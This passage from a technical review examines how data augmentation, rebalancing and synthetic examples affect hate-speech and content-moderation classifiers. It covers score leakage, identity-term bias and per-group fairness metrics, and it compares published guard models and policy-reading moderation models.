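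The same classifier breaks the ceiling on both of the study's other original datasets, by margins too large for rounding to explain.

| Dataset | Hateful share | Reported accuracy | Highest possible macro-F1 | Reported macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit-hate tweets | 24.0% | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Gab and Reddit | 36.0% | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| Stormfront | 10.9% | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.982 |

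Accuracy and macro-F1 nearly always agree when half the examples are hateful. With 500 hateful examples, 500 non-hateful ones and 18 errors, both are 0.982, however the errors are split between the two classes. The researchers therefore most likely scored this classifier on rebalanced data. That data may well have included altered copies, because AUC on Stormfront also rose, from 0.819 to 0.997. AUC does not depend on the share of hateful sentences, so rebalancing alone would not raise it, but training on other versions of the test sentences would. No pretrained model in the study exceeded 0.932 on that dataset.

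Leakage is an inference here, because the paper states that augmentation took place only during training. But it also describes ten-fold cross-validation within the training data for this classifier and no other. If the copies were added before the data was divided into folds, the statement would be true, but a sentence and its altered copy could still end up in different folds. Another possibility is a mislabelled score, since F1 pooled over all decisions always equals accuracy when each text has one label. That would explain the matching figures but not the jump in AUC. A score on the 10% of sentences set aside for testing would settle the question. Without one, the 98.2% is not evidence that altered copies help word-counting classifiers.

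### The order of work

Removing duplicates should come first, because social media datasets contain repeated posts even before augmentation. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found duplicates in 18 of 20 collections. After they removed both exact duplicates and near-duplicates, which are texts that differ by only a few characters, 79% of the Waseem and Hovy tweets remained. Deleting training tweets that nearly matched a test tweet lowered F1 on that set from 84.2 to 83.0, and on a small set of rumours from 62.6 to 43.0. On one hate-speech set the score rose. Natural duplicates seem to inflate hate-speech scores much less than deliberate copying does. But some identical posts in these collections have different labels, and augmenting the data before resolving these conflicts will multiply them.

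Researchers should then split the data so that, where the data allow it, all posts by one author go to the same side and the test posts are newer than the training posts. The Stormfront dataset includes user and post identifiers, so researchers can also keep sentences from one post together. Many dataset publishers leave out such identifiers. The organisers of the 9,000-tweet collection refused, citing privacy, when Arango and colleagues asked which tweets shared an author. A split can instead use the texts themselves. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) splits two hate-speech datasets using a model's internal features. Scores fell, and the models failed to predict some classes at all.

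The team should make copies only after splitting the data, and only from training posts. An 80/20 split that keeps the class mix leaves 64 hateful and 736 harmless posts for training, so the team needs 672 hateful copies to balance the classes. It should also build its synonym lists, filters and generators without the test labels. It has to make new copies for each round of cross-validation, and also when it sets aside part of the training data to choose the number of copies. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) recommends keeping an original and all its copies in the same fold, and notes that removing exact duplicates is not enough when records differ in only one or two details.

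The test set should contain only real posts, in the proportions in which the team collected them. Here that means 16 hateful posts and 184 harmless ones, too few for a precise score. Five-fold cross-validation would test each of the 80 hateful posts once, using a classifier trained without any version of that post. The team still could not measure how well the classifier detects hate against older people when the only post about them is in the training set, and when that post is in the test set, the classifier would have no example to learn from.

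## Studies of under-represented groups and identity terms

A hate-speech detector can treat a group unfairly by missing hate aimed at the group or by flagging harmless posts that mention it, many of them written by its own members. Augmentation may reduce the missed hate while adding false alarms, so a fair test has to measure both errors for each group, though most experiments measure only one.

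### Enlarging 1,000 posts about seven groups

In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli took 1,000 random posts from the Measuring Hate Speech collection and added about 30,000 more. Annotators had recorded which of seven categories each post in the collection concerns, whether or not the post is hateful. Race and gender are the most common categories, and age is the least common.

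They trained DeBERTa-v3 on the 1,000 posts alone, on exact copies of them up to a total of 31,000, on the posts plus EDA copies, and on the posts plus texts from several language models. Some prompts named a group, with the requests split equally among the groups. They ran everything on five random samples, and the table gives the average hate-class F1. The last column is for Llama 3.1 8B, with three example posts and the group's name in the prompt.

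| Posts about | No augmentation | Exact copies | EDA | Generated by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.701 |
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.678 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
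| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

EDA raised the score for every group and beat every set of generated texts on all groups except age, where Llama 3.1 did best. Its lead of 0.031 was smaller than the variation between runs (0.06 for EDA and 0.08 for Llama).

The gap between the best and worst group's scores also shrank, from 0.271 to 0.224 with EDA and to 0.232 with exact copies. Repetition alone accounts for most of EDA's gain on origin and religion, and for about a third of its gain on gender and disability.

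Scarcity does not explain all the differences between groups. Posts about disability are rare, yet the classifier handled them better than posts about origin. Casula and Tonelli suggest that posts about origin and religion are hard to classify because these categories are broad, since each nationality and faith attracts its own insults.

Adding exact copies raised the score for every group, by 0.010 to 0.086, but raised the overall score by only 0.001. This is puzzling because nearly every post in the collection concerns at least one group. The reason may be that posts about two groups count twice in the group scores, but one of the figures could also be wrong.

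#### What EDA changed

EDA's lead over exact copies may have little to do with the words it altered. Half of the 30,000 EDA texts are labelled hateful, whereas the exact copies appear to keep the original mix, about 26% hateful. EDA therefore both balanced the classes and altered the texts, and Casula and Tonelli did not test exact copies with balanced classes.

The published scores allow a rough count of the errors. If 257 of every 1,000 test posts are hateful, as in the whole collection, the hate-class F1 and macro-F1 imply these numbers:

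| Training data | Hateful posts caught, of 257 | Harmless posts flagged, of 743 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 152 | 58 | 163 |
| With EDA | 206 | 114 | 165 |

With EDA, the classifier caught about 54 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 56 more harmless ones. Lowering its threshold might have had much the same effect. The trade may still be worthwhile, but the share of harmless posts flagged roughly doubled, from 8% to 15%. This matters for fairness because all but 48 of the 35,243 posts in the collection concern one of the groups, so almost all the false alarms were on posts about them. In one harmless post in the collection, someone who wears a hijab jokes about people who would rather stand on the bus than take the next seat. Casula and Tonelli did not report false alarms by group, so it is unclear whether some groups had more than others.

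They define fairness as independence between a classifier's output and the group. Taken literally, this requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts about every group, which makes little sense if posts about some groups are more often hateful. Their tables instead compare hate-class F1 across groups. This measure is more sensible, but it combines missed hate and false alarms in one score.

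### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, which tests separately whether a classifier misses hate speech and whether it wrongly flags harmless text. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 sets of short sentences. Eighteen sets each contain one kind of hateful sentence, such as threats or slurs, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

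They tested two BERT models and two commercial detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences each one labelled correctly.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Neutral statement that names a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
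| Praise of a group | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slur that members of a group have reclaimed | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

The first BERT model flagged about four in five neutral statements, such as "We are a group of immigrants." SiftNinja scored perfectly on neutral statements and praise only because it flagged hardly anything, even open hatred. These results date from 2020 and are weak evidence about current detectors, but each row still describes a mistake worth testing for.

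On HateCheck, the classifier that Casula and Tonelli trained without augmentation had a hate-class F1 between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the group. EDA raised this to between 0.40 and 0.64, and the Llama texts in the table above raised it to between 0.20 and 0.43. However, 68.8% of the sentences are hateful, so a program that flags everything would score about 0.8. Every classifier scored below that, so the gains may mostly come from flagging more sentences, whether hateful or not. Casula and Tonelli did not report results for exact copies. They also did not report results for the harmless sentences, which would have shown whether the gains came with more identity-term bias.

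It is also hard to say whether EDA made these scores fairer. The gap between the best and worst groups' scores grew from 0.15 to 0.24, but the ratio of the best score to the worst fell from 2.5 to 1.6. Casula and Tonelli describe the results as more even, which is true of the ratio but not of the gap.

### Realistic texts and useful texts

In the 2024 version of the study, Casula and Tonelli found that their annotators' judgments of how much the generated texts read like real posts hardly matched the classifiers' scores, so the more realistic texts did not necessarily help more.

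| How the texts were generated | Realistic texts, in a sample of 70 | Hateful texts that passed the filter | Hate-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated texts | – | – | 0.652 |
| T5, three examples | 0% | 15,000 | 0.700 |
| Flan-T5, three examples | 86% | 300 | 0.662 |
| OPT, trained on the posts | 0% | 15,000 | 0.652 |
| OPT, trained on the posts, group named | 66% | 500 | 0.683 |

Nonsensical texts from T5, an older Google model, tied with one other set-up for the best hate-class F1 of any generated set in that version. Adding 15,000 nonsensical texts from OPT, a Meta model, gave no gain, so quantity does not explain T5's result. Perhaps T5's texts still contained words typical of hateful posts, and the classifier learned from those. Casula and Tonelli leave the question open.

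Naming the group in the prompt usually made the texts more realistic and their labels more accurate, but it did not reliably improve the classifier. In the 2025 experiment, the Llama set-up that performed best on age produced texts about the requested group only 53% of the time.

Mixing 15,000 generated texts with 15,000 EDA copies worked slightly better than EDA alone. The best mixture raised the hate-class F1 from 0.714 to 0.722 overall and from 0.601 to 0.628 on religion. Casula and Tonelli think EDA makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes while generated texts widen its vocabulary. They also warn that generated texts can make a classifier rely more on the names of groups.

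### How copies tie a group's name to hate

This can happen with the moderation team's data, where the word "deaf" appears in four of the 80 hateful posts and two of the 920 harmless ones. Suppose every altered copy keeps the word. The table compares the original data with two sets in which the hateful class is enlarged in different ways, and a third that also has more harmless posts about deaf people.

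| Training set | Hateful posts with "deaf" | Harmless posts with "deaf" | Hateful share of posts with "deaf" | How much more common "deaf" is in hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 4 of 80 | 2 of 920 | 67% | 23 times |
| Ten copies of every hateful post | 44 of 880 | 2 of 920 | 96% | 23 times |
| Hateful copies shared equally among four groups | 230 of 920 | 2 of 920 | 99% | 115 times |
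| The same, plus 228 harmless posts with "deaf" | 230 of 920 | 230 of 1,148 | 50% | 1.25 times |

Including ten copies of every hateful post raises the hateful share to 96%, but it does so by making every word look more hateful. "Deaf" is still 23 times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones, so a higher classification threshold could largely undo the change.

Balancing the groups, though meant to treat deaf people equally, does more damage. The word "deaf" becomes 115 times as common in hateful posts, and no single threshold can correct that because the distortion is much larger for deaf people than for women. A classifier that mostly counts words would flag "My deaf neighbour is teaching me to sign" as hateful with near certainty.

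Adding harmless posts about deaf people removes most of the link between the word "deaf" and hate. For the word to be no more predictive of hate than any other, the team would need 46 harmless posts to match the four hateful ones, given the original 8% share of hate. It has two. Pretrained models read words in context, so they may not follow these ratios exactly, but the imbalance in the training data still favors relying on the name.

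The team could also give its two harmless posts 23 times their normal weight, which has the same effect on the counts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, use weights to remove the link between identity terms and labels, and need only a list of those terms. They report less bias without a significant loss of performance elsewhere. With only two posts, though, the team's classifier would depend heavily on how two people happened to write.

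### Adding harmless texts about the same groups

Dixon and colleagues tested the remedy. In their Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, until the share of toxic texts for each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They assumed that encyclopedia text is harmless, and confirmed this for 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked. They also balanced the texts by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier might otherwise have learned to treat long texts as harmless. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages.

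To measure the bias, they filled templates with 51 identity terms and counted errors separately for each term. For a term t, the false-positive rate FPR_t is the share of harmless sentences with that term that the classifier flags. The false positive equality difference adds up how far each term's rate lies from the overall rate:

FPED = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless sentences overall, 40% of those with "deaf" and 12% of those with "women". The two terms add 0.30 and 0.02 to the false positive equality difference (FPED). The false negative equality difference (FNED) is calculated the same way from the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. If both are zero, the classifier satisfies equality of odds, which requires the same error rates for every group.

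| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Harmless passages with the terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| FPED (harmless sentences flagged) | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| FNED (toxic sentences missed) | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The reported equality differences exceed 51, the maximum for a sum over 51 terms, so they apparently add up all ten training runs. On that reading, the average term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 points at first and by about 10 points after the harmless texts were added. Adding random passages did not help, so the improvement came from what the harmless texts contained. The improvement was partial, but performance on ordinary comments barely fell, and the new texts made up less than 4% of the data.

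*ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o Mini to turn 160 handwritten Portuguese sentences about Black people and women into about 50,000 texts on nine groups, roughly half of them harmless. Annotators changed about 6% of the toxicity labels in a test sample of 5,208.

A classifier trained on these texts found 94% of the toxic texts in its own test set but only 17% of those in a set of Brazilian tweets. A classifier trained on those tweets found only 10 of the 2,472 toxic texts in the generated test set. Brito and colleagues did not train a version without the harmless examples, so it is unclear how much those examples reduced identity-term bias. The results suggest that teams should mix such texts with real posts rather than rely on them alone.

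### Swapping gender words

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, began with a classifier that labelled "You are a good woman" sexist. Its training data was about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, collected by searching for terms common in sexist posts. Park and colleagues swapped male and female words throughout the training data and added the swapped tweets with their original labels. They then tested the classifier on 576 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender.

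When the two groups are the same size, the equality difference is the gap between their error rates. The table gives the results for one of the three networks, a recurrent network that started from pretrained word vectors.

| Training | AUC on real tweets | AUC on paired sentences | Gap in false positives | Gap in missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
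| With swapped tweets | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Swaps and word vectors with less gender bias | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Both, after training on a larger tweet collection | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

The swaps almost closed the gap between men and women, and the score on real tweets fell by less than one point. They helped less on the other two networks, leaving gaps in false positives of about 10 points.

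The network trained with swapped tweets treated men and women nearly alike, but it still could not reliably tell insults from compliments. Its AUC on the paired sentences was 0.657, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Part of the reason may be that it had learned to detect sexism, while the sentences contained general insults such as "stupid".

Training on better data worked at least as well as swapping. Without any swaps, the same network had gaps of 0.037 and 0.017 and an AUC of 0.997 on the paired sentences when trained on 60,000 tweets that Founta and co-workers had collected more systematically. Park and colleagues credit the dataset's size, class balance and collection method. When they trained the network first on that dataset and then on the sexist tweets, the AUC on the paired sentences rose, as the last row shows, but performance on the sexist tweets fell the most.

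### Counterfactual edits and false alarms

Counterfactual edits reverse a text's label but usually keep its subject, so they might provide harmless examples about a group. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether training on such edits reduces false alarms. They trained BERT on original posts alone or on a mixture of originals and edits written by people, then tested it on posts with gender words or identity terms from other datasets. They also tested it on HateCheck, using only the sentences about women for sexism.

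| Test | Training data | Sexist or hateful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | Originals | 36% | 16% | 0.57 |
| | With edits | 67% | 37% | 0.65 |
| Hate speech, real posts | Originals | 56% | 36% | 0.60 |
| | With edits | 76% | 43% | 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Originals | 43% | 32% | 0.49 |
| | With edits | 59% | 49% | 0.53 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Originals | 65% | 24% | 0.67 |
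| | With edits | 87% | 8% | 0.88 |

Macro-F1 rose in all four cases, but false alarms also rose in three of them. On real posts, the edits helped BERT separate sexist from harmless texts, because the share it flagged rose by 31 percentage points for sexist posts and by only 21 for harmless ones. On the HateCheck sentences about women, the increases were 16 and 17 points, so BERT flagged more of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

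The sexism result is surprising at first, because all the edits in that experiment were harmless versions of sexist posts. A likely reason is that both people and ChatGPT tend to make a sexist post harmless by deleting the gender words, as Sen and colleagues found in 2023. Suppose an editor turns "Deaf people are unfit to teach" into "Some people are unfit to teach". The two texts have opposite labels and differ only in the word "deaf", so the pair teaches the classifier that "deaf" is what makes a text hateful. Changing "unfit" to "fit" would instead teach it that mentioning deaf people does not make a text hateful, since the harmless text would mention them too.

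The 2022 experiment by Sen and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared edits to identity or gender words with edits to other parts of the text, such as adding a negation. On HateCheck, models trained on edits to identity or gender words had the most false alarms for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, an equal mixture of the two kinds of edits reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

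It would also explain the exception, hate speech on HateCheck, where false alarms fell from 24% to 8%. About 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, for instance from hatred to affection. The classifier trained on them correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other classifier had flagged. But it also flagged more harmless real posts than before, so its success on template sentences did not carry over to them.

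The 2023 study compared edits by people with edits by language models. RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, did best on outside hate-speech datasets when it trained on human edits, with ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best. Sen and colleagues scored these classifiers by macro-F1 and did not publish false-positive rates for them. They found that hateful edits adding an identity word were easier for the classifier to learn, and they caution that this could strengthen the link between such words and hate.

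### Where swaps fail

Swapping identity terms works only if a sentence deserves the same label whichever group it names. This condition fails for slurs, which have no neutral list of equivalents. A program can replace "deaf" with "blind", but a slur for one group has a history and force that a word for another group may lack. Swapping neutral names also leaves many hateful posts unchanged. Casula and Tonelli point out that hateful posts in the Measuring Hate Speech collection often use slurs where HateCheck's templates use neutral names.

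The problem is worse across languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Lists of groups also transfer poorly. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that some groups on English lists, such as Sikhs, are irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society. A Dutch team that used an English list would train its classifier on some sentences that people there are unlikely to write.

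Evans and colleagues pointed out that stereotypes often do not carry over from one group to another. Stereotypes can also lose their meaning in translation. Brito and colleagues give the example of the American stereotype about Black people and watermelon, which means nothing in Portuguese.

One solution is to swap one group's name for another only where the meaning stays much the same. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) uses a language model to estimate how likely each swapped sentence is, and discards swaps that change the meaning drastically. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) trains BERT to give a sentence and its similar swaps the same output. It tests stereotypes separately, because a classifier can fairly treat a stereotype about one group differently from the same sentence about another.

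This filter may reject harmless swaps about groups that people seldom write about, because the language model estimates how likely a sentence is from its training text. The model may give "My deaf neighbour is a pilot" a low probability for that reason alone, although the team lacks harmless examples of this kind.

### How much a test by group can tell

Even per-group average scores can hide identity-term bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that gives all comments containing "short" higher toxicity scores than comments containing "tall". Within each group, it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones very well, with an AUC of 0.93. When they pool three such groups, the AUC falls to 0.79 because harmless comments with "short" outrank toxic comments with "tall".

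The pinned AUC mixes comments about one group with an equally large sample of all comments before calculating the score. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* later measured two errors separately. One AUC compares harmless comments about a group with toxic comments that don't mention it, and is low when the classifier rates harmless comments as toxic because they name the group. Another compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments that don't mention it, and is low when the classifier misses hate against the group. The moderation team should use both, because one error can offset the other in a single figure.

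Groups with few posts also give noisy results. Suppose the team finds 20 harmless posts about deaf people and the classifier flags three. The measured false-positive rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. With 200 posts and 30 flags, the range narrows to about 10% to 21%. Real collections often have too few posts to narrow the range this much. In the Portuguese social media posts that Brito and colleagues merged for testing, the recall of 0.54 for older people is based on 44 posts.

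Templates can produce any number of sentences, and every group gets the same ones, so a difference in scores must come from the group's name. However, they cover only the wordings and groups that someone wrote down. HateCheck has no sentences about older people, so Casula and Tonelli could not use it to check their result on age. They also treated the groups as separate, which leaves out hate aimed specifically at trans women, for example.

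Tests based on words in the text don't record who wrote it, so they also miss unfairness towards writers. The same bias can harm different people depending on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, this harms people who want to discuss gay life. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner, and everyone else has to wait.

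## What builders of moderation systems report

Companies that run moderation systems can find more hateful examples in their own traffic, which academic researchers usually can't do. Perhaps for this reason, few of these companies rely on altered copies. Their papers mostly describe searching for new examples, generating them, or discarding some of the harmless ones.

### OpenAI's 2022 classifier

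*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for hateful, sexual, violent and harassing text and for text about self-harm. Only 0.017% of the sampled user prompts, about one in 5,900, contained hateful threats.

To find more, they used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. Part of each batch was random, part came from texts that the classifier scored as likely to be harmful, and part from texts it was least sure about. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. After three rounds, 3.09% of the texts chosen this way were hateful, against 0.17% of texts chosen at random. At those rates, someone looking for 80 hateful texts would read about 2,600 texts instead of 47,000. The random part matters because the other two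 parts would miss hateful texts that the classifier scores near zero.

OpenAI also had GPT-3 write texts for categories with little or no data, and people labelled them. Other examples came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which was labelled hateful when the subject was a group of people and harmless when it was an object such as "black blanket". The templates were meant to reduce identity-term bias, since an earlier version of the model had classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence.

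The table gives scores on OpenAI's own traffic, averaged over three runs. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
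| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped the classifier detect hate, but the real ones helped more in every row. Markov and colleagues did not publish a score for the real texts without the synthetic ones, so it is unclear whether the synthetic ones were still useful once the real ones were added. They also generated twice as many examples as they had labelled, taking each label from the prompt. This made the classifier worse, and they suspect that wrong labels were the cause.

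Identity-term bias remained. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay". In the templates as they describe them, every sentence that names a group is hateful, so a classifier could still treat the name as a sign of hate. The harmless passages that Dixon and colleagues added avoid this problem.

Public data caused a similar problem. The training set included HateCheck sentences, and 17 of the 21 examples with the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful. The classifier then sometimes flagged the phrase on its own. HateCheck is also no longer a fair test of the classifier, which was trained on it.

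### Guard models since 2024

Most of the newer documentation is about guard models, which check what people ask a chatbot and how it answers. A request for a hateful joke is a different kind of text from a hateful post, so results for guard models apply only loosely to social media.

In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024) used identity-term swaps. One language model looked for words such as "male" or "Japanese", and another replaced them with a random term from the same category while keeping the grammar correct. People removed the bad results, and the rest kept their original labels, though the developers concede that some labels may no longer fit. The paper does not give the number of swapped texts or a score for a model trained without them. The categories it names are gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion. It omits disability and age, although its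 definition of hate speech covers both.

The rest of their data was mostly written by language models, which produced 120,000 texts. They added 14,000 from an existing collection, then cut the total to 15,000 before paying people to label it. They removed near-duplicates and most of the texts that a base model already classified with confidence. They trained on 10,500 of the remaining texts, so their method was almost the opposite of expanding a small dataset.

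IBM's developers balanced their data by choosing which examples to label. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) first had people label 7,000 pairs of prompts and chatbot answers. An early version of the model then classified 11,000 more answers, only 409 of them as unsafe. For the next round of labelling, the researchers wanted the 1,000 examples the model was least sure about, but they also wanted balance, so they took 400 classified as unsafe and 600 classified as safe. Because the 400 were nearly all the unsafe answers they had, uncertainty can hardly have influenced which ones they chose.

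Mistral's developers came closest to oversampling. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a yes/no question about a text, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Because their method produces more "no" than "yes" examples, the developers repeat each "yes" example several times, rewording the question and instructions but keeping the text the same. They do not report how many repetitions they used or how the model performs without them.

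They measured the effect of adding 4.4 million examples, made by having a language model rewrite safe texts as unsafe ones. F1 rose from 61.1 to 84.4 out of 100 on a validation set, but the same language models had written that set. On Aegis v2, a public safety dataset, F1 fell from 88.5 to 87.1. About 62% of the validation set is harmful, so flagging everything would score an F1 of about 77, well above the 61.1 the model scored without generated data. Accuracy on that set rose from 62.7% to 77.6%, so the model learned something beyond flagging more.

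Other developers control the mix by deciding what to generate or keep:

- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses 1.26 million generated records. Only 35.0% are harmful, and 47.9% are harmless texts close to the boundary, which teach the model what it should not flag.
- *DT-Guard* (2026) cuts 1.12 million examples to 811,897, of which 39% are unsafe and 5.5% borderline.
- Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, combined human-labelled and generated examples, 1.19 million in all. It paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake".

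The Qwen Team also found that doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive about borderline texts, as the theory of class proportions predicts. The team used this effect by training some models on extra safe examples and others on extra unsafe ones, then labeling texts "controversial" when the models disagreed.

These documents are good evidence of what developers do but weaker evidence of what works. Companies choose which comparisons to publish, and when a model improves after several changes, readers cannot tell which one helped. Outsiders often cannot check the results either. OpenAI, for example, could not release its test set of real traffic for privacy and legal reasons.

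### A direct test in Taiwan

Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese phone company, published a comparison of training with and without generated examples. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Meta's Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese prompts. They had 669 real unsafe examples and used a language model to turn safe prompts into unsafe ones. People checked the generated prompts and kept 633 of about 2,650.

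The test set had 665 prompts, 133 of them unsafe. The error counts below follow from the published rates.

| Training set | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,078 prompts, half unsafe, none generated | 3 | 9 | 0.956 |
| 2,336 prompts, half unsafe, 633 of them generated | 5 | 5 | 0.962 |
| 16,267 prompts, 7% unsafe, 633 of them generated | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |

Adding the generated prompts reduced total errors from 12 to 10, which could easily be chance, and the model's ability to rank prompts hardly changed. The larger set also gave the model about twice as many training updates, and Chu and colleagues did not train on exact copies for comparison. The counts imply that all 633 generated prompts went into training and that the unsafe test prompts were real, which avoids the common fault of testing on generated prompts.

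The set with natural proportions produced the fewest false alarms, so balancing the classes was not necessary here. However, it had far more safe examples than the balanced sets. The safe test prompts were probably easy, because Chu and colleagues drew them from texts that had received low toxicity scores.

### Models that read a written policy

A trained classifier has to infer the moderation rules from labelled examples, so it performs worse when examples are scarce. A policy-reading model is a large language model that receives the rules as text along with the post and judges whether the post breaks them. If the moderation team writes that calling deaf people unfit to teach counts as hate, the model can apply that rule without any labelled examples. The team can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model.

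OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind. The smaller one is a further-trained version of gpt-oss-20b, the model that could still barely tell hateful tweets from harmless ones after the Monash researchers trained it on altered copies. OpenAI recommends the approach when harms change quickly, the rules are subtle, explanations matter more than speed, or developers, like the moderation team, have too few samples to train a good classifier. OpenAI has since published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of teen-safety rules written as prompts.

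These models still depend on labelled data, which someone else has already supplied. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on other policies.

An independent test suggests the approach works on real posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. On the random posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 and Bluesky's own moderation system 0.22. The published scores fit 24 violations, slightly fewer than 2.7% implies. By that count, Gemini found 16 and wrongly flagged 13 other posts, while Bluesky's system found three and wrongly flagged none. The exact scores are uncertain because there were so few violations, which included pornography and gore as well as hate.

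Detailed rules helped, roughly halving the share of posts the models flagged. Showing Gemini past moderation decisions instead of rules worked about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost about three times as much. Specialised safety training did not guarantee that a model could follow new rules. Llama Guard scored 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it came from, and it still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy.

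### Cost, speed and smaller languages

Training data still matters where moderation relies on a small classifier. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard. The company's policy-reading system has used up to 16% of all computing power in some product launches. For topics such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the relevant texts to the larger model.

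Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini on their 4,000 posts, or about $12,000 per million. An open model, Gemma 4, processed 49 posts with images per minute under the full policy. Bluesky's users wrote about 3.7 million posts a day in the period studied, so checking them all at that speed would take around 50 copies of the model running at once. A large platform could afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer forum.

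*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained classifier with models that read a policy. Reflection, the researchers' employer, makes the classifier, which covers 14 kinds of harm and does not read a policy. The table shows how much harmful text each model caught while flagging at most 5% of safe texts.

| Model | Computing per text, relative to Iris | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
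|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (trained classifier) | 1 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral | 2.0 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 3.0 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general model) | 14.2 | 66.1% | 39.5% |

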